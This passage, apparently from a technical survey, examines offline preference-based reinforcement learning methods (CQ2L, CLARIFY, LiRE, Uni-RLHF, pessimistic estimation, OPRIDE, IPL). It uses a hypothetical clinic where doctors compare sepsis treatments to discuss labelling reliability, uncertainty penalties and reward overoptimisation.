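The table gives average D4RL scores over five training runs with different random seeds. The MuJoCo column covers nine locomotion datasets, and the AntMaze column covers six maze datasets. CPI is another offline method in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

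| Method | Answers | MuJoCo | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | none | 79.1 | 49.0 |
| OAP | 100,000 | 82.3 | 48.6 |
| CPI | none | 89.9 | 69.3 |
| CQ2L | 90,000 | 91.4 | 75.8 |

CQ2L improved greatly on CQL, the algorithm it extends. Its lead over OAP is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues copied OAP's scores from the 2023 paper because OAP's code isn't public, and the AntMaze scores come from an older version of the datasets. OAP also started from a weaker algorithm. It raised TD3+BC's AntMaze average of 24.6 by 24.0 points, while CQ2L raised CQL's by 26.8. On the nine MuJoCo datasets, OAP gained 9.5 points and CQ2L gained 12.3, so most of the gap between the two methods comes from their starting points.

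CPI, which uses no preference answers, came within 1.5 points of CQ2L on MuJoCo and scored higher on three of the six AntMaze datasets. CQ2L's clearest advantage was in the large mazes, where it scored 65.4 and 73.2 against CPI's 20.6 and 45.2. Zhou and colleagues suggest that preferred actions near the data can link separate recorded stretches, which would help most on long routes.

Some of the gain over CQL may come from the varying constraint rather than the answers. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also varies the constraint from state to state, in ordinary offline learning. Zhou and colleagues ran ablations of the familiarity filter and the varying constraint on four tasks. The filter helped in the mazes and mattered less for locomotion. Isolating the value of the 90,000 answers would also require running CQ2L with the varying constraint but no answers.

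### What the answers cost

Zhou and colleagues compare their 90,000 queries with 250,000 steps of online practice for rival methods. The best of those, SPOT, averaged 88.1 on MuJoCo and 76.35 on AntMaze, so CQ2L roughly matched it without any online practice for its own policy. That is useful where practice is dangerous, but 90,000 questions are a lot for people to answer. The clinic's 25,370 stays contain at most 456,660 steps, so its doctors would have to judge about one step in five. Even at ten seconds each, this would take 250 hours.

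The labeller for these questions was the value function of a stronger policy, not a person. Zhou and colleagues trained it with the method from *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024), which trains a policy first on recorded data and then in the environment. In that paper's experiments, the second stage took 100,000 steps for most versions and 250,000 for one. The OAP labellers used three million such steps for locomotion and one million for the mazes.

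The environment interaction therefore took place during the labeller's training. Anyone who can train such a labeller already has a stronger policy and could use it directly. Yang, Wang and colleagues reply that expert models are often proprietary, so an owner might answer queries without releasing the model. A company with a tested robot controller might do this. The clinic has no such model and can consult only its doctors.

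*Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the learner's own value function instead of a labeller to choose the preferred action. This saves labelling time, but it also adds no outside knowledge that could correct the value function's errors.

### Whether people could answer

A simulated labeller compares the expected returns after each action and picks the higher one, however small the difference. One action in a long run may change the return very little. If the expected returns differ by 0.1, a person would pick the better action only 52.5% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model. The results for OAP and CQ2L are therefore weak evidence of how either method would perform with human answers.

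Some of these questions would be almost impossible for a person to answer. An AntMaze action is a set of commands to eight joints at a single moment. A dose is easier to understand, but its effects depend on everything that follows. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes comparing actions as demanding because the expert has to know the long-term outcome. An expert who compares finished trajectories can see the outcome of each.

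The doctor would also need to know who will treat the patient afterwards. Suppose a high dose is worth 10 if a stronger policy continues the treatment but 2 if the learner's current policy does, while a low dose is worth 7 with the stronger policy and 6 with the current one. The simulated labeller assumes that the stronger policy continues, so it prefers the high dose. A learner that can't yet manage the follow-up would do better with the low dose. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe an earlier method that judged each action by letting the current policy continue, which would favour the low dose. A doctor asked only "which is better?" might assume either policy, or the hospital's usual care.

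*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) formalizes this difficulty. It models a choice between unfinished runs as depending on the rewards so far plus the value the person expects from the final state onwards. When each run is a single dose, the choice may depend mostly on that expected value. A doctor who overestimates the benefit of vasopressors could then choose the wrong dose even if they want exactly what the reward measures. Asking colleagues with the same training might not help, because they may make the same mistake.

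People seem to look beyond immediate rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret, meaning how far behaviour falls short of the best available decisions, predicted people's choices in a grid world better than the sum of rewards did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training and question formats that encourage people to judge this way. But a patient's response to a drug is much harder to foresee than where a move leads on a grid.

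The wording of the question may matter too. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), AI models scored individual actions from recorded attempts at a task. Actions that achieved a subgoal scored only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing when the models were asked whether the task would now succeed, but 0.36 higher when they were asked whether the action had helped. Doctors might also find it easier to say whether a dose helped than to predict survival, although a dose that helps now can still be the worse choice over three days. The clinic could try both wordings on past cases, but its records would show only what happened after the dose the patient received.

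## Getting reliable answers from people and other labellers

In most experiments so far, a program answered the questions. Doctors can get tired or misread a chart, and their answers depend on how the clinic asks the question.

### What to decide before the first question

The clinic first has to decide how much of a stay to show. In robot studies, the clips are short. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) showed people 50-step videos lasting 1.5 seconds, and *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) used 25-step segments. Such clips are long enough to show whether a robot is falling over, but a single four-hour step of a hospital record may be too short to show whether a drug worked. A full 72-hour stay shows the result, but it takes longer to read and the answer gives less indication of which of the 18 steps mattered.

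The doctor and the reward model should have roughly the same information. If a doctor prefers one stay because of a scan that isn't among the 48 variables, the reward model has to fit that preference using something else, such as a lower heart rate. Hiding the scan avoids this, but then the doctor may judge the stay wrongly.

Instructions can make answers more consistent. For a walking robot, Mu and colleagues told labellers to choose the more stable segment, to consider speed and smoothness only if stability was equal, and to consider posture only if those were equal too. But a rule like this fixes part of the reward in advance. Labellers must prefer a slightly steadier robot to a much faster one, and a reward model can reproduce that only by weighting stability so heavily that speed hardly counts. If the clinic told its doctors to consider survival first and ventilator time second, it would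 learn nothing about how they trade one against the other.

"No difference" and "I can't tell" should be separate answers. "No difference" is evidence that two returns are close, so it makes sense to train on it as a tie. "I can't tell" may only mean that a chart is missing half its blood tests, and treating it as a tie would train the reward model to rate the two treatments as equally good. Choi and colleagues train on ties, while Mu and colleagues let the labeller skip a pair and leave skipped pairs out when fitting the reward model.

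### Uncertain pairs can be hard to judge

Reward models may disagree about a pair of segments because nobody has judged a similar pair, or because the two segments are about equally good. The second reason could apply to behaviours E and F in the earlier example. If each behaviour's true value is halfway between the two models' estimates, both are worth 3.5 and a doctor would see no difference. Neither the disagreement rule nor Yang and colleagues' score accounts for whether a person could judge the pair.

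Mu and colleagues measured how often this happens with a simulated labeller that skips a pair when

|R(A) − R(B)| < ε × H × (average reward per step)

where H is the number of steps in a segment. If the average reward is 2 and ε is 0.5, the labeller skips any two 50-step segments whose returns differ by less than 50. The table gives the share of questions that it could answer at ε = 0.5.

| Task | No selection | Ensemble disagreement | CLARIFY |
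|---|---|---|---|
| dial-turn | 47.0% | 31.7% | 76.3% |
| hammer | 50.3% | 12.7% | 62.7% |
| sweep-into | 36.7% | 25.6% | 68.7% |
| walker-walk | 36.3% | 15.6% | 46.9% |

On "hammer", the labeller skipped about seven of every eight questions that the disagreement rule chose. Even so, the rule led to better policies. On seven robot-arm tasks with 1,000 questions each, the average success rate was 45.7% with OPRL and 25.4% with no selection, so a few informative answers seem to have helped more than many easy ones.

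The 25.4% is somewhat doubtful, though, because two of the paper's tables conflict. In the main table, the method without selection scores 14.46 on dial-turn and 23.25 on sweep-into. In another table, for the same number of questions, it scores 57.33 and 61.00, which are exactly OPRL's scores in the main table. The second table probably lists OPRL's results under the wrong name. If it doesn't, the disagreement rule had no advantage on those two tasks.

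### Selecting questions that people can answer

CLARIFY, the method in the last column, uses the skipped questions to learn which pairs are hard:

1. Ask about some random pairs, and record each answer or skip.
2. Train a network that turns every segment into a list of 16 numbers, which serves as its position in a space. Training moves two segments apart if the labeller could choose between them, and together if the labeller skipped the pair. It also draws the preferred segments from different pairs towards each other, and does the same with the rejected ones.
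3. Draw candidate pairs, and mostly keep those whose distance is typical of pairs that the labeller could answer.
4. Among these, ask about the pairs on which the reward models disagree most. Return to step 2 until the query budget runs out.

Suppose the labeller has answered 30% of the pairs at a short distance and 80% of those at a long distance. If these are the only two distances, the formula for step 3 gives the long-distance pairs about 20 times the weight of the short-distance pairs.

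The last step matters because the reward model learns little from questions with obvious answers. When Mu and colleagues simply asked about the pairs that looked clearest, the success rate fell from 77.5% to 61.3% on dial-turn and from 68.0% to 48.6% on sweep-into. They suggest this was probably because the selected pairs were too similar to one another.

The full CLARIFY method averaged 57.8% success on the seven robot-arm tasks, compared with 45.7% for OPRL and 87.0% for training with the true reward. CLARIFY also scored highest on the two locomotion tasks, which used 500 and 200 questions. When the labeller skipped more pairs (ε = 0.7), it came first on eight of the nine tasks.

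The researchers then answered questions about the walking robot themselves, 100 in each of three runs per method. They could answer 63% of CLARIFY's questions and 53% of OPRL's, and their answers matched the hidden reward 87% of the time with CLARIFY and 67% with OPRL. Per 100 questions, that is about 55 correct and 8 wrong answers with CLARIFY, against 36 correct and 18 wrong with OPRL. The resulting policies scored 421 with CLARIFY and 266 with OPRL. People outside the team might do worse, since these labellers knew the task well and their instructions followed the components of the hidden reward.

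Avoiding hard pairs usually does little harm, because when two treatments are about equally good, choosing the worse one makes little difference to the outcome. It can do more harm when small differences add up over a long stay, or when a pair is hard only because the chart is poor. In the second case, the clinic should improve the chart before it drops the question.

### Ranked lists

Doctors could also rank several stays instead of judging separate pairs. LiRE, the method of Choi and colleagues, builds the ranking from pairwise comparisons. It compares each new segment with one in the middle of the list, then with one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on until it finds the right place. Tied segments share a rank.

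Take four stays whose true order, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. The list starts with B.

- D is worse than B, so the list is B, D.
- A is better than B, so the list is A, B, D.
- C is worse than B, the middle stay, but better than D. The list is A, B, C, D.

The doctor has answered four questions, but the ranking contains six preferences: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Two of them, A over C and A over D, follow from the others. Six independent answers have 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, whereas four stays can be ranked in only 24 ways without ties. The reward model may still benefit from training on all six pairs, but counting them as six independent answers overestimates the evidence.

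The errors aren't independent either. Suppose the doctor wrongly says that D is better than B and makes no other mistake. The program next compares A with D, which is now first in the list, and then compares C with D and with A. The final order is A, C, D, B. One wrong answer has produced two wrong preferences, D over B and C over B, even though the doctor never compared C with B.

Choi and colleagues limited each list to 100 answers, so 500 answers made five lists. These lists contained about 237 segments and implied preferences for about 5,700 pairs. Asking 500 separate questions would have covered up to 1,000 segments but only 500 pairs. In a clinic, lists could save a lot of reading because each doctor would see the same patient stays again, but 237 stays represent fewer kinds of patient than 1,000 do.

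With 500 simulated answers, LiRE averaged 74.8% success on eight robot-arm tasks, compared with 42.5% for OPRL and 40.4% for separate random pairs. Training with the true reward gave 86.1%. OPRL did better than LiRE on one task, "sweep", with 94.1% against 77.5%.

Part of the gain had nothing to do with ranking. LiRE also replaces the exponential Bradley-Terry formula with a linear one,

P(A ≻ B) = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B))

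which requires positive returns and spreads the predicted rewards of good segments further apart. For three tasks, the paper gives success rates for all four combinations.

| Questions and formula | box-close | dial-turn | lever-pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, exponential | 10.3% | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| Ranked lists, exponential | 22.7% | 65.9% | 57.9% |
| Separate pairs, linear | 11.3% | 77.3% | 70.2% |
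| Ranked lists, linear | 51.5% | 79.1% | 95.7% |

On dial-turn the linear formula alone accounts for almost all of the improvement, while box-close needed both changes.

Random mistakes did less damage to LiRE than to separate pairs with the same formula, even when Choi and colleagues reversed up to 30% of the answers. Coarse answers were more of a problem. The simulated labeller declared a tie when two returns were within 12.5 of each other, and raising that threshold to 25 removed the advantage of ranking on a button-pressing task. A list is useful because it has many levels (about nine on average here), and a doctor who can distinguish only three grades of outcome can't provide that many.

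One of the researchers also gave 200 answers for each method on a new button-pressing dataset. With the linear formula, ranked lists led to a success rate of 90.7%, compared with 43.3% for separate pairs. This comparison covers only one person and one task.

When Mu and colleagues tested LiRE on dial-turn with 1,000 answers, its success rate was 46.2%, compared with 76.9% in the original paper, although both used the same setting for data quality. They discarded the close pairs that LiRE would have recorded as ties, and LiRE needs ties to place segments in its list. Their segments were also twice as long, so the missing ties may not fully explain the drop. Still, a clinic that wants ranked lists should let doctors declare ties and keep those ties in the data.

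### Larger groups of labellers

In Shin and colleagues' pilot with six volunteers, described earlier, policies each trained on one volunteer's answers scored between 114.4 and 122.0 when the disagreement rule chose the comparisons. The similar scores suggest that ordinary people can answer such questions reliably. But the volunteers all had the same goal, so the pilot provides little evidence about differences in what people want.

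The program couldn't retrain seven reward models fast enough between questions, so the volunteers judged a fixed set of random pairs beforehand. A clinic could choose questions in batches overnight instead of making doctors wait.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected answers on a much larger scale for *Uni-RLHF*. About 100 paid workers, none with experience in reinforcement learning or robotics research, labelled data for 30 tasks. Each worker received a description of the task, standards for judging it and five examples with an expert's explanation. The researchers mixed in questions that experts had already answered, and discarded labels that fell below a set accuracy.

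They tested these precautions on a simulated left turn in traffic, for which experts had labelled 300 segments. The examples and the filter each improved accuracy, and together they brought agreement with the experts to 98%. That figure covers only the labels that passed the filter, and good driving is fairly easy to recognise, so the result may not carry over to sepsis.

The researchers also trained policies on crowd labels and on labels that a program generated from the true reward. The scores below are for implicit Q-learning with an ordinary reward network, averaged over three runs per dataset. Random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100.

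| Datasets | True reward | Program's labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9) | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| AntMaze (6) | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 |
| Robotic hand (9) | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 |

Crowd labels did nearly as well as the program's labels. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison doesn't include a meaningless reward, and Shin and colleagues found that such a reward also gives good results on many of the locomotion datasets. The results also depended on the algorithm. With TD3+BC on the locomotion tasks, crowd labels scored 51.9 and the program's labels scored 74.8.

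In other tests, people did better than the program. In simulated driving, crowd labels led to an average success rate of 71%, compared with 63% for the program's labels and 70% for a carefully designed reward with eight components. On the Atari game Breakout, with 2,000 comparisons, crowd labels led to a score of 33.5, compared with 3.0 for the program's labels and 79.9 for the true reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the program misses later consequences because it only adds up the rewards within a segment, whereas people can judge the situation as a whole. In Breakout, a person can see that the ball is about to get past the paddle, even if the score hasn't changed yet.

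*Preference Transformer* (2023) is designed to model this kind of judgement. Its reward for a step can depend on earlier steps, and it weights each step, so a moment when a robot nearly falls can count for more than the steady walking around it. With real human preferences, it solved control tasks on which earlier methods failed. Yuan and colleagues got mixed results from a similar model. With crowd labels and implicit Q-learning, their model raised the robotic-hand average from 49.3 to 54.1 but lowered the locomotion average from 73.3 to 69.1.

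### What an answer may mean

The Bradley-Terry model, as most of these methods use it, assumes that people compare the rewards added up within each segment. They may instead be judging how well each agent acted in the circumstances, as the grid-world study of regret mentioned earlier suggests. When outcomes aren't random, the regret of a segment is

(best return possible from its start) − (rewards in the segment + best return possible from its end)

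A regret of zero means that every action was as good as any available.

A doctor might compare these two segments:

| | Best possible at start | Rewards in segment | Best possible afterwards | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: severe shock, excellent treatment | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| B: mild illness, too much fluid | 18 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

B has the higher total reward, but a doctor who judges by regret would prefer A, with a probability of 98% if we put negative regret into the Bradley-Terry formula. The doctor's answer is not a mistake, but if the program wrongly assumes that the doctor was adding up rewards, it will train the reward model to predict a higher return for A. Because A's steps mostly show a patient in severe shock, the reward model may learn that severe shock is worth more than mild illness. A policy trained on that model would then be rewarded for keeping patients in shock.

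The opposite mistake is also possible. If the doctor chose B because that patient fared better, but the program interprets the choice as based on regret, it will rate B's treatment as better and wrongly count giving too much fluid as good practice.

The clinic can reduce the ambiguity by choosing pairs carefully. If two segments start from the same state, the best possible return from that state is the same for both and cancels out of the comparison. If both also run to the end of the stay, there are no later rewards to count, so the two assumptions give the same preference. No two patients are identical, but matching them by severity on arrival and showing complete stays would help. The clinic should also replace "which is better?" with a more specific question, such as "which patient did better?" or "which patient received better treatment?", and fit the reward model to match that question.

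When patients respond unpredictably, the formula for regret also counts bad outcomes caused by luck as bad treatment. A doctor who allows for luck when judging treatment is using yet another standard.

### Disagreement between people

Two doctors may give different answers because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. Fitting a single reward to everyone's answers hides which reason applies. If 60% of doctors strongly prefer treatment A and 40% strongly prefer B, the Bradley-Terry model fits a return advantage of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, for A. The model could fit the same value if every doctor mildly preferred A, though none of them does.

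Sometimes no reward fits the majority's answers. Suppose one doctor ranks three treatments A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each doctor is consistent, but any scores we give the treatments will contradict at least one majority. If we built a ranked list from majority votes, it would depend on the order in which we added the treatments. It's safer for each doctor to build a separate list.

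The clinic can find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking the same doctor some questions again on another day and asking other doctors the same questions. If each doctor makes random mistakes on 10% of answers, a doctor will give the same answer twice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Two doctors who want the same thing should also agree 82% of the time. If they agree on only 65% of questions, while each repeats their own answers 82% of the time, random mistakes can't explain the gap.

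A filter like the one Yuan and colleagues used removes careless workers, but it would also remove a careful doctor who cares more than the chosen expert about avoiding ventilation. Questions with an undisputed answer, such as whether a quick recovery is preferable to an early death, are better for detecting carelessness. Where doctors disagree about values, the clinic has to decide whose preferences the policy should follow.

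### Answers from language and vision-language models

The language model that Tan and colleagues used to score discharge summaries can label thousands of hospital stays, a task that would tire human labellers. Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can similarly compare clips of a robot. But a model's mistakes may follow a pattern, in which case querying it again is likely to produce the same mistakes.

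Scores also create linked errors, much as ranked lists do. If the model gives a stay a score of 5 when it should be 3, every pair that compares this stay with one correctly scored 4 will be wrong. The program pairs only stays with different scores, so the pairs provide no direct information about differences among stays with the same score.

An overall agreement rate can hide such errors. Suppose a model's labels match those of the clinic's doctors on 180 of 200 test pairs, or 90%. If the 20 disagreements are scattered, the labels may be good enough. But if all 20 fall among 30 pairs where the choice depends on whether to give vasopressors early, the model matches the doctors on only a third of those pairs, which is worse than guessing. More labels from the same model would only reinforce the error in the reward model. The clinic should therefore check agreement separately for each treatment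 decision that the new policy might change, and ask the doctors wherever agreement is poor.

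## Training a policy when data and answers are incomplete

Suppose the clinic's doctors have compared treatments A and B for similar patients 100 times and preferred A 60 times. They have compared C with A only once, and preferred C. The usual way to fit a reward model is maximum likelihood, which picks the rewards that make these answers most probable. It puts A's reward above B's by log(60/40), or about 0.41. The single answer about C becomes more probable as C's reward rises, so C gets the highest reward the program allows, and a policy trained on these rewards gives everyone C.

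One win is weak evidence, though. If C were 1 point worse than A, it would still win a single comparison 27% of the time under the Bradley-Terry model.

A cautious estimate instead uses the lowest reward that fits the answers reasonably well. If we set A's reward to 0 and rule out any reward for C that would give the observed win a probability below 5%, we exclude only rewards below −2.94. By the same standard, B's reward could be as low as about −0.74.

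| Treatment | Comparisons | Most likely reward | Lowest plausible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 101 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 100 | −0.41 | −0.74 |
| C | 1 | the maximum allowed | −2.94 |

The cautious policy gives A, and would do so even if C were the best treatment. A few more answers could change its choice. If C won five comparisons out of five against A, its lowest plausible reward would be 0.2, and the policy would switch to C.

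### A formal version of the failure

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that this failure can persist no matter how many answers people give. Their abstract example can be restated with two drugs. Drug X lowers a patient's reward by 1, and drug Y raises it by 0.1. The true rewards are 0 for neither drug, 0.1 for Y alone, −1 for X alone and −0.9 for both.

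Out of n comparisons, n − 1 are between both drugs and X alone. These measure only the effect of Y, because the patient gets X either way. The remaining comparison is between X alone and neither drug. With probability 0.27, X alone is preferred by chance, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of X's effect is then usually positive. The resulting policy gives X, with or without Y, and does at least 1 worse than giving Y alone.

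Zhu and colleagues conclude that the policy's average loss is at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons above 1. One step in their proof assumes more than 500 comparisons, although the failure seems to occur with fewer. A million more comparisons between taking both drugs and taking X alone wouldn't help.

Their pessimistic method works in three steps:

1. Find the maximum-likelihood rewards.
2. Form the set of all rewards close enough to them to be plausible, given the answers.
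3. Score each policy by its lowest value over this set, and choose the policy with the highest score.

In the example, the plausible effects of X include very harmful ones, so any policy that gives X gets a low score. The effect of Y is well known from the other n − 1 comparisons. The loss of the pessimistic policy therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so 100 times as many answers reduce the bound to a tenth. In general, the bound has the form

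loss ≤ constant × √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × coverage coefficient

where d is the number of features that determine the reward and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The coefficient is large when the comparisons say little about what the best policy does. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for problems with a given coverage, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, so the lowest plausible reward must be measured relative to a reference option. That reference was A in the first example and is giving neither drug in the theorem. Zhu and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, using the option that appears most often in the data. In their own example, that option is X alone, which is in every comparison. Relative to X alone, adding Y looks safe and stopping X looks uncertain. The bound then no longer shrinks as n grows,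 and the pessimistic policy may continue giving X. The clinic would need both a medical and a statistical reason for its choice of reference.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Zhu and colleagues note that their method may not be directly usable with a neural network, and their error bound for more complicated rewards includes a term that doesn't go to zero as more answers are collected. Practical methods therefore replace the set of plausible rewards with a penalty.

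### Penalties for uncertain rewards and uncertain transitions

When it trains its final policy, the method of Pace and colleagues maximises the total of

R(s, a) − λ_R × u_R(s, a) − λ_T × u_T(s, a)

Here R is the average prediction of the reward models, and u_R is the largest difference between any two of their predictions. The last term penalizes disagreement between transition models. The method also uses this penalty when it simulates trajectories for its questions. The weights λ_R and λ_T set the strength of the two penalties.

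Suppose the clinic is choosing between four treatments, and consider only the immediate score of each.

| Treatment | R | u_R | u_T | No penalty | λ_R = 1 only | λ_T = 1 only | Both = 1 | Both = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.25 | **0.15** |
| Often given, often judged | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.4** | 0 |
| Often given, rarely judged | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | **0.7** | 0.2 | −1.0 |
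| Rarely given | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | **0.9** | **0.8** | 0.1 | 0 | −1.8 |

Without the reward penalty, the policy can choose a treatment whose effects are well known but which doctors may not prefer. Without the transition penalty, it can choose a treatment because the transition model predicts an outcome doctors clearly want, even though that prediction may be wrong. If both penalties are too strong, the policy returns to routine care, and the clinic has wasted its doctors' time.

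Because more answers can reduce only u_R, the two weights need separate settings.

The practical penalty can also overstate disagreement between reward models, particularly when they are learned from comparisons. An answer is evidence about the total reward of a trajectory, and many ways of dividing that total between steps may fit equally well. Suppose two reward models assign the same return to an 18-step stay, but one gives 0.1 more to each of the first nine steps and the other gives 0.1 more to each of the last nine. The penalties still add up to 1.8. Pace and colleagues' theory avoids this by measuring disagreement over whole trajectories, but their practical version adds it up step by step.

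The free constant in the reward can also distort the penalty. Suppose one model's rewards are 0.5 higher than another's everywhere, which doesn't affect comparisons between trajectories of equal length. If, apart from this offset, the first model rates one treatment 0.2 higher and another 0.2 lower, the models disagree equally about both treatments, but the penalties are 0.7 and 0.3. Subtracting each model's average reward over the records before comparing the models would remove most of this effect.

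### When the models agree and are wrong

Disagreement among reward models is only a proxy for their error. In the first example, OPRL's seven reward models would all train on the same 101 answers, which include C's lucky win and no evidence against C. The models might disagree about how good C is, but they would probably agree about whether it beats A.

Pace and colleagues train each model on a random sample of the answers, which helps somewhat. A sample of 101 answers drawn with replacement misses the one comparison of C about 37% of the time, but with five models there is still about a 10% chance that every sample includes it. A model trained without that comparison has no evidence about C, so its prediction for C depends on its starting weights and on how it generalises from A and B.

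A larger ensemble makes it less likely that every model trains on the lucky answer, but it can't correct an error that all the answers share. Suppose that in every pair the doctors judged, the patient who recovered faster had also received more fluids. Each model could learn to reward fluids themselves, whichever answers it trained on. All the models would then assign a high reward to giving extra fluids to a patient with heart failure, for whom they may be dangerous, and the penalty would be close to zero because the models agree.

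Zhu and colleagues' method would handle the lucky win better, because how cautious it is depends on how much information the comparisons give about each feature, rather than on whether several networks happen to agree. But it depends on having the right features, and if heart failure isn't one of them, the method will make the same mistake about fluids.

### How training exploits errors in the reward

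Training searches for whatever the reward model rates highest, so it favours estimates that are too high, as it does with value estimates. Suppose 100 policies are equally good, and the model's estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The policy that looks best will appear about 2.5 points better than it is. With only 10 policies, it would appear about 1.5 points better, so the overestimate grows as the search becomes more thorough.

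The errors also tend to grow as the policy moves away from the records. Suppose doctors judged treatments with average doses up to 2, and within that range the higher dose was usually better. The reward model extends that pattern to doses that nobody judged.

| Average dose | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 |

As training raises the dose from 1, the policy improves and then gets worse while its predicted reward keeps rising, a pattern called reward overoptimisation. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues in which the true reward also rose and then fell during training, and they connect this with the failure of maximum likelihood in their own theorem.

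A researcher with a simulator can stop training near the peak, but the clinic sees only the predicted reward, so it has to limit the policy in advance. Keeping the policy close to the records would help, but a limit tight enough to prevent a dose of 4 might also prevent a useful change elsewhere.

### OPRIDE's smaller discount

OPRIDE, a method from Yang and colleagues, limits overoptimisation by lowering the discount factor γ. A reward error of 0.01 at every step can add up to 1 when γ is 0.99, but only to 0.033 when γ is 0.7. With the lower γ, however, rewards more than a few steps ahead have little effect on the policy, so OPRIDE uses it only where its value estimates are least certain.

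In each batch of recorded steps, the program finds the 30% for which its value functions' estimates differ most. It uses a discount factor of 0.7 for those steps and 0.99 for the rest. For example, if the immediate reward is 0 and the next state has an estimated value of 8, the training target is 5.6 for a step among the 30% and 7.92 for any other step.

Lowering the discount is cautious only if values are positive. If the next state has a value of −8, the lower discount changes the target from −7.92 to −5.6, which makes the step look better. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining rewards between 0 and 1. A clinic whose reward model gives −1 for a death would encourage the policy to take uncertain steps that lead to death. It could add a constant to make every reward positive, but that would favour longer stays.

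Yang and colleagues test the adjustment in several experiments. In the cleanest one, they keep the questions random and change how policy training handles uncertainty. They compare against Provable Data Sharing (PDS), a method from 2023. Each score is an average over five training runs with ten answers.

| Task | PDS, random questions | OPRIDE's discount, random questions |
|---|---|---|
| bin-picking | 53.4 | 71.9 |
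| button-press-wall | 59.4 | 77.2 |
| door-close | 62.4 | 72.3 |
| faucet-close | 46.2 | 59.4 |
| peg-insert-side | 12.4 | 13.8 |
| reach | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| sweep | 8.0 | 28.7 |

Scores averaged 46.6 with PDS and 58.1 with OPRIDE's discount. The discount clearly helped on some tasks, such as button-press-wall, where scores varied little between runs. On bin-picking, the gap is about the size of the reported spread for PDS, and on two tasks the discount made almost no difference. OPRIDE's own questions raised the average to 83.5, so they contributed more than the discount.

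An appendix table that appears to show a much larger advantage for adjusting the discount over penalising the reward mixes the effects of better questions and better training. Its scores for penalising the reward are the PDS scores above, which used random questions, while its scores for adjusting the discount come from the full OPRIDE method, which selects its own questions.

The results also depend on the settings. The next table shows how they changed when Yang and colleagues varied the lower discount on the first four tasks, this time using OPRIDE's own questions.

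| Lower discount | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 74.1 | 78.3 | 84.7 | 76.8 | 72.6 | 71.0 |

A discount of 0.95 makes hardly any adjustment, and 0.5 makes too much. The average drops by six to eight points on either side of 0.7, although Yang and colleagues describe the method as robust to the choice of discount. Similarly, the average rises from 70.8 when the lower discount applies to 10% of steps to 84.7 at 30%, then falls to 73.9 at 50%. They recommend a larger share for harder tasks.

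Another drawback of a fixed share is that 30% of the steps get the lower discount however many answers the doctors give, even if the value functions almost agree. Yang and colleagues also tried dividing the discount by a number that grows with the variance, which leaves it unchanged where the variance is small. This version averaged 83.6 over the seven tasks, compared with 83.5 for the fixed share. It might suit a clinic better, since it would lower the discount less as the evidence improved.

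### Training without a separate reward model

Another approach skips the reward model and fits the policy or its value function directly to the answers. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, point out that the usual method can involve up to four separately trained networks, and that errors in the reward network spread to the others. Their method, IPL, relies on the fact that a value function already contains a reward. For a fixed policy, the equation that links one step's value to the next can be rearranged as

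r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average of V(s′) over next states)

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. If Q(s, a) is 5, the average of V(s′) is 4 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 5 − 3.96 = 1.04. IPL adds up these implied rewards over each segment and puts the totals into the Bradley-Terry model. It then minimises

−Σ [ μ log P_Q(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) log P_Q(B ≻ A) ] + λ ψ(r_Q)

The first part is the usual cross-entropy loss, computed from implied rewards instead of predicted ones. The second part, ψ, penalises large implied rewards, typically by squaring them. Training alternates between minimising this loss and updating V with an ordinary offline algorithm.

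The penalty is necessary because adding a positive constant to every reward raises Q without changing the predicted answers, so the values could otherwise rise indefinitely. But the penalty is different from pessimism. If we refit the first example with the squares of the three rewards added to the loss, the estimates become 0.23 for C, 0.08 for A and −0.31 for B. C's reward is no longer enormous, but it is still the highest. A much stronger penalty would put A first, but it would also shrink the difference between A and B, which 100 answers support.

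Hejna and Sadigh prove that, under suitable conditions, IPL finds the best policy for the reward that fits the answers with this penalty. It should therefore reach the same result as fitting that reward first and training on it perfectly, with fewer networks to train and fewer settings to tune. In their 2023 experiments with human answers, IPL was competitive with methods that used large transformer models for the reward, and its results varied less between runs.

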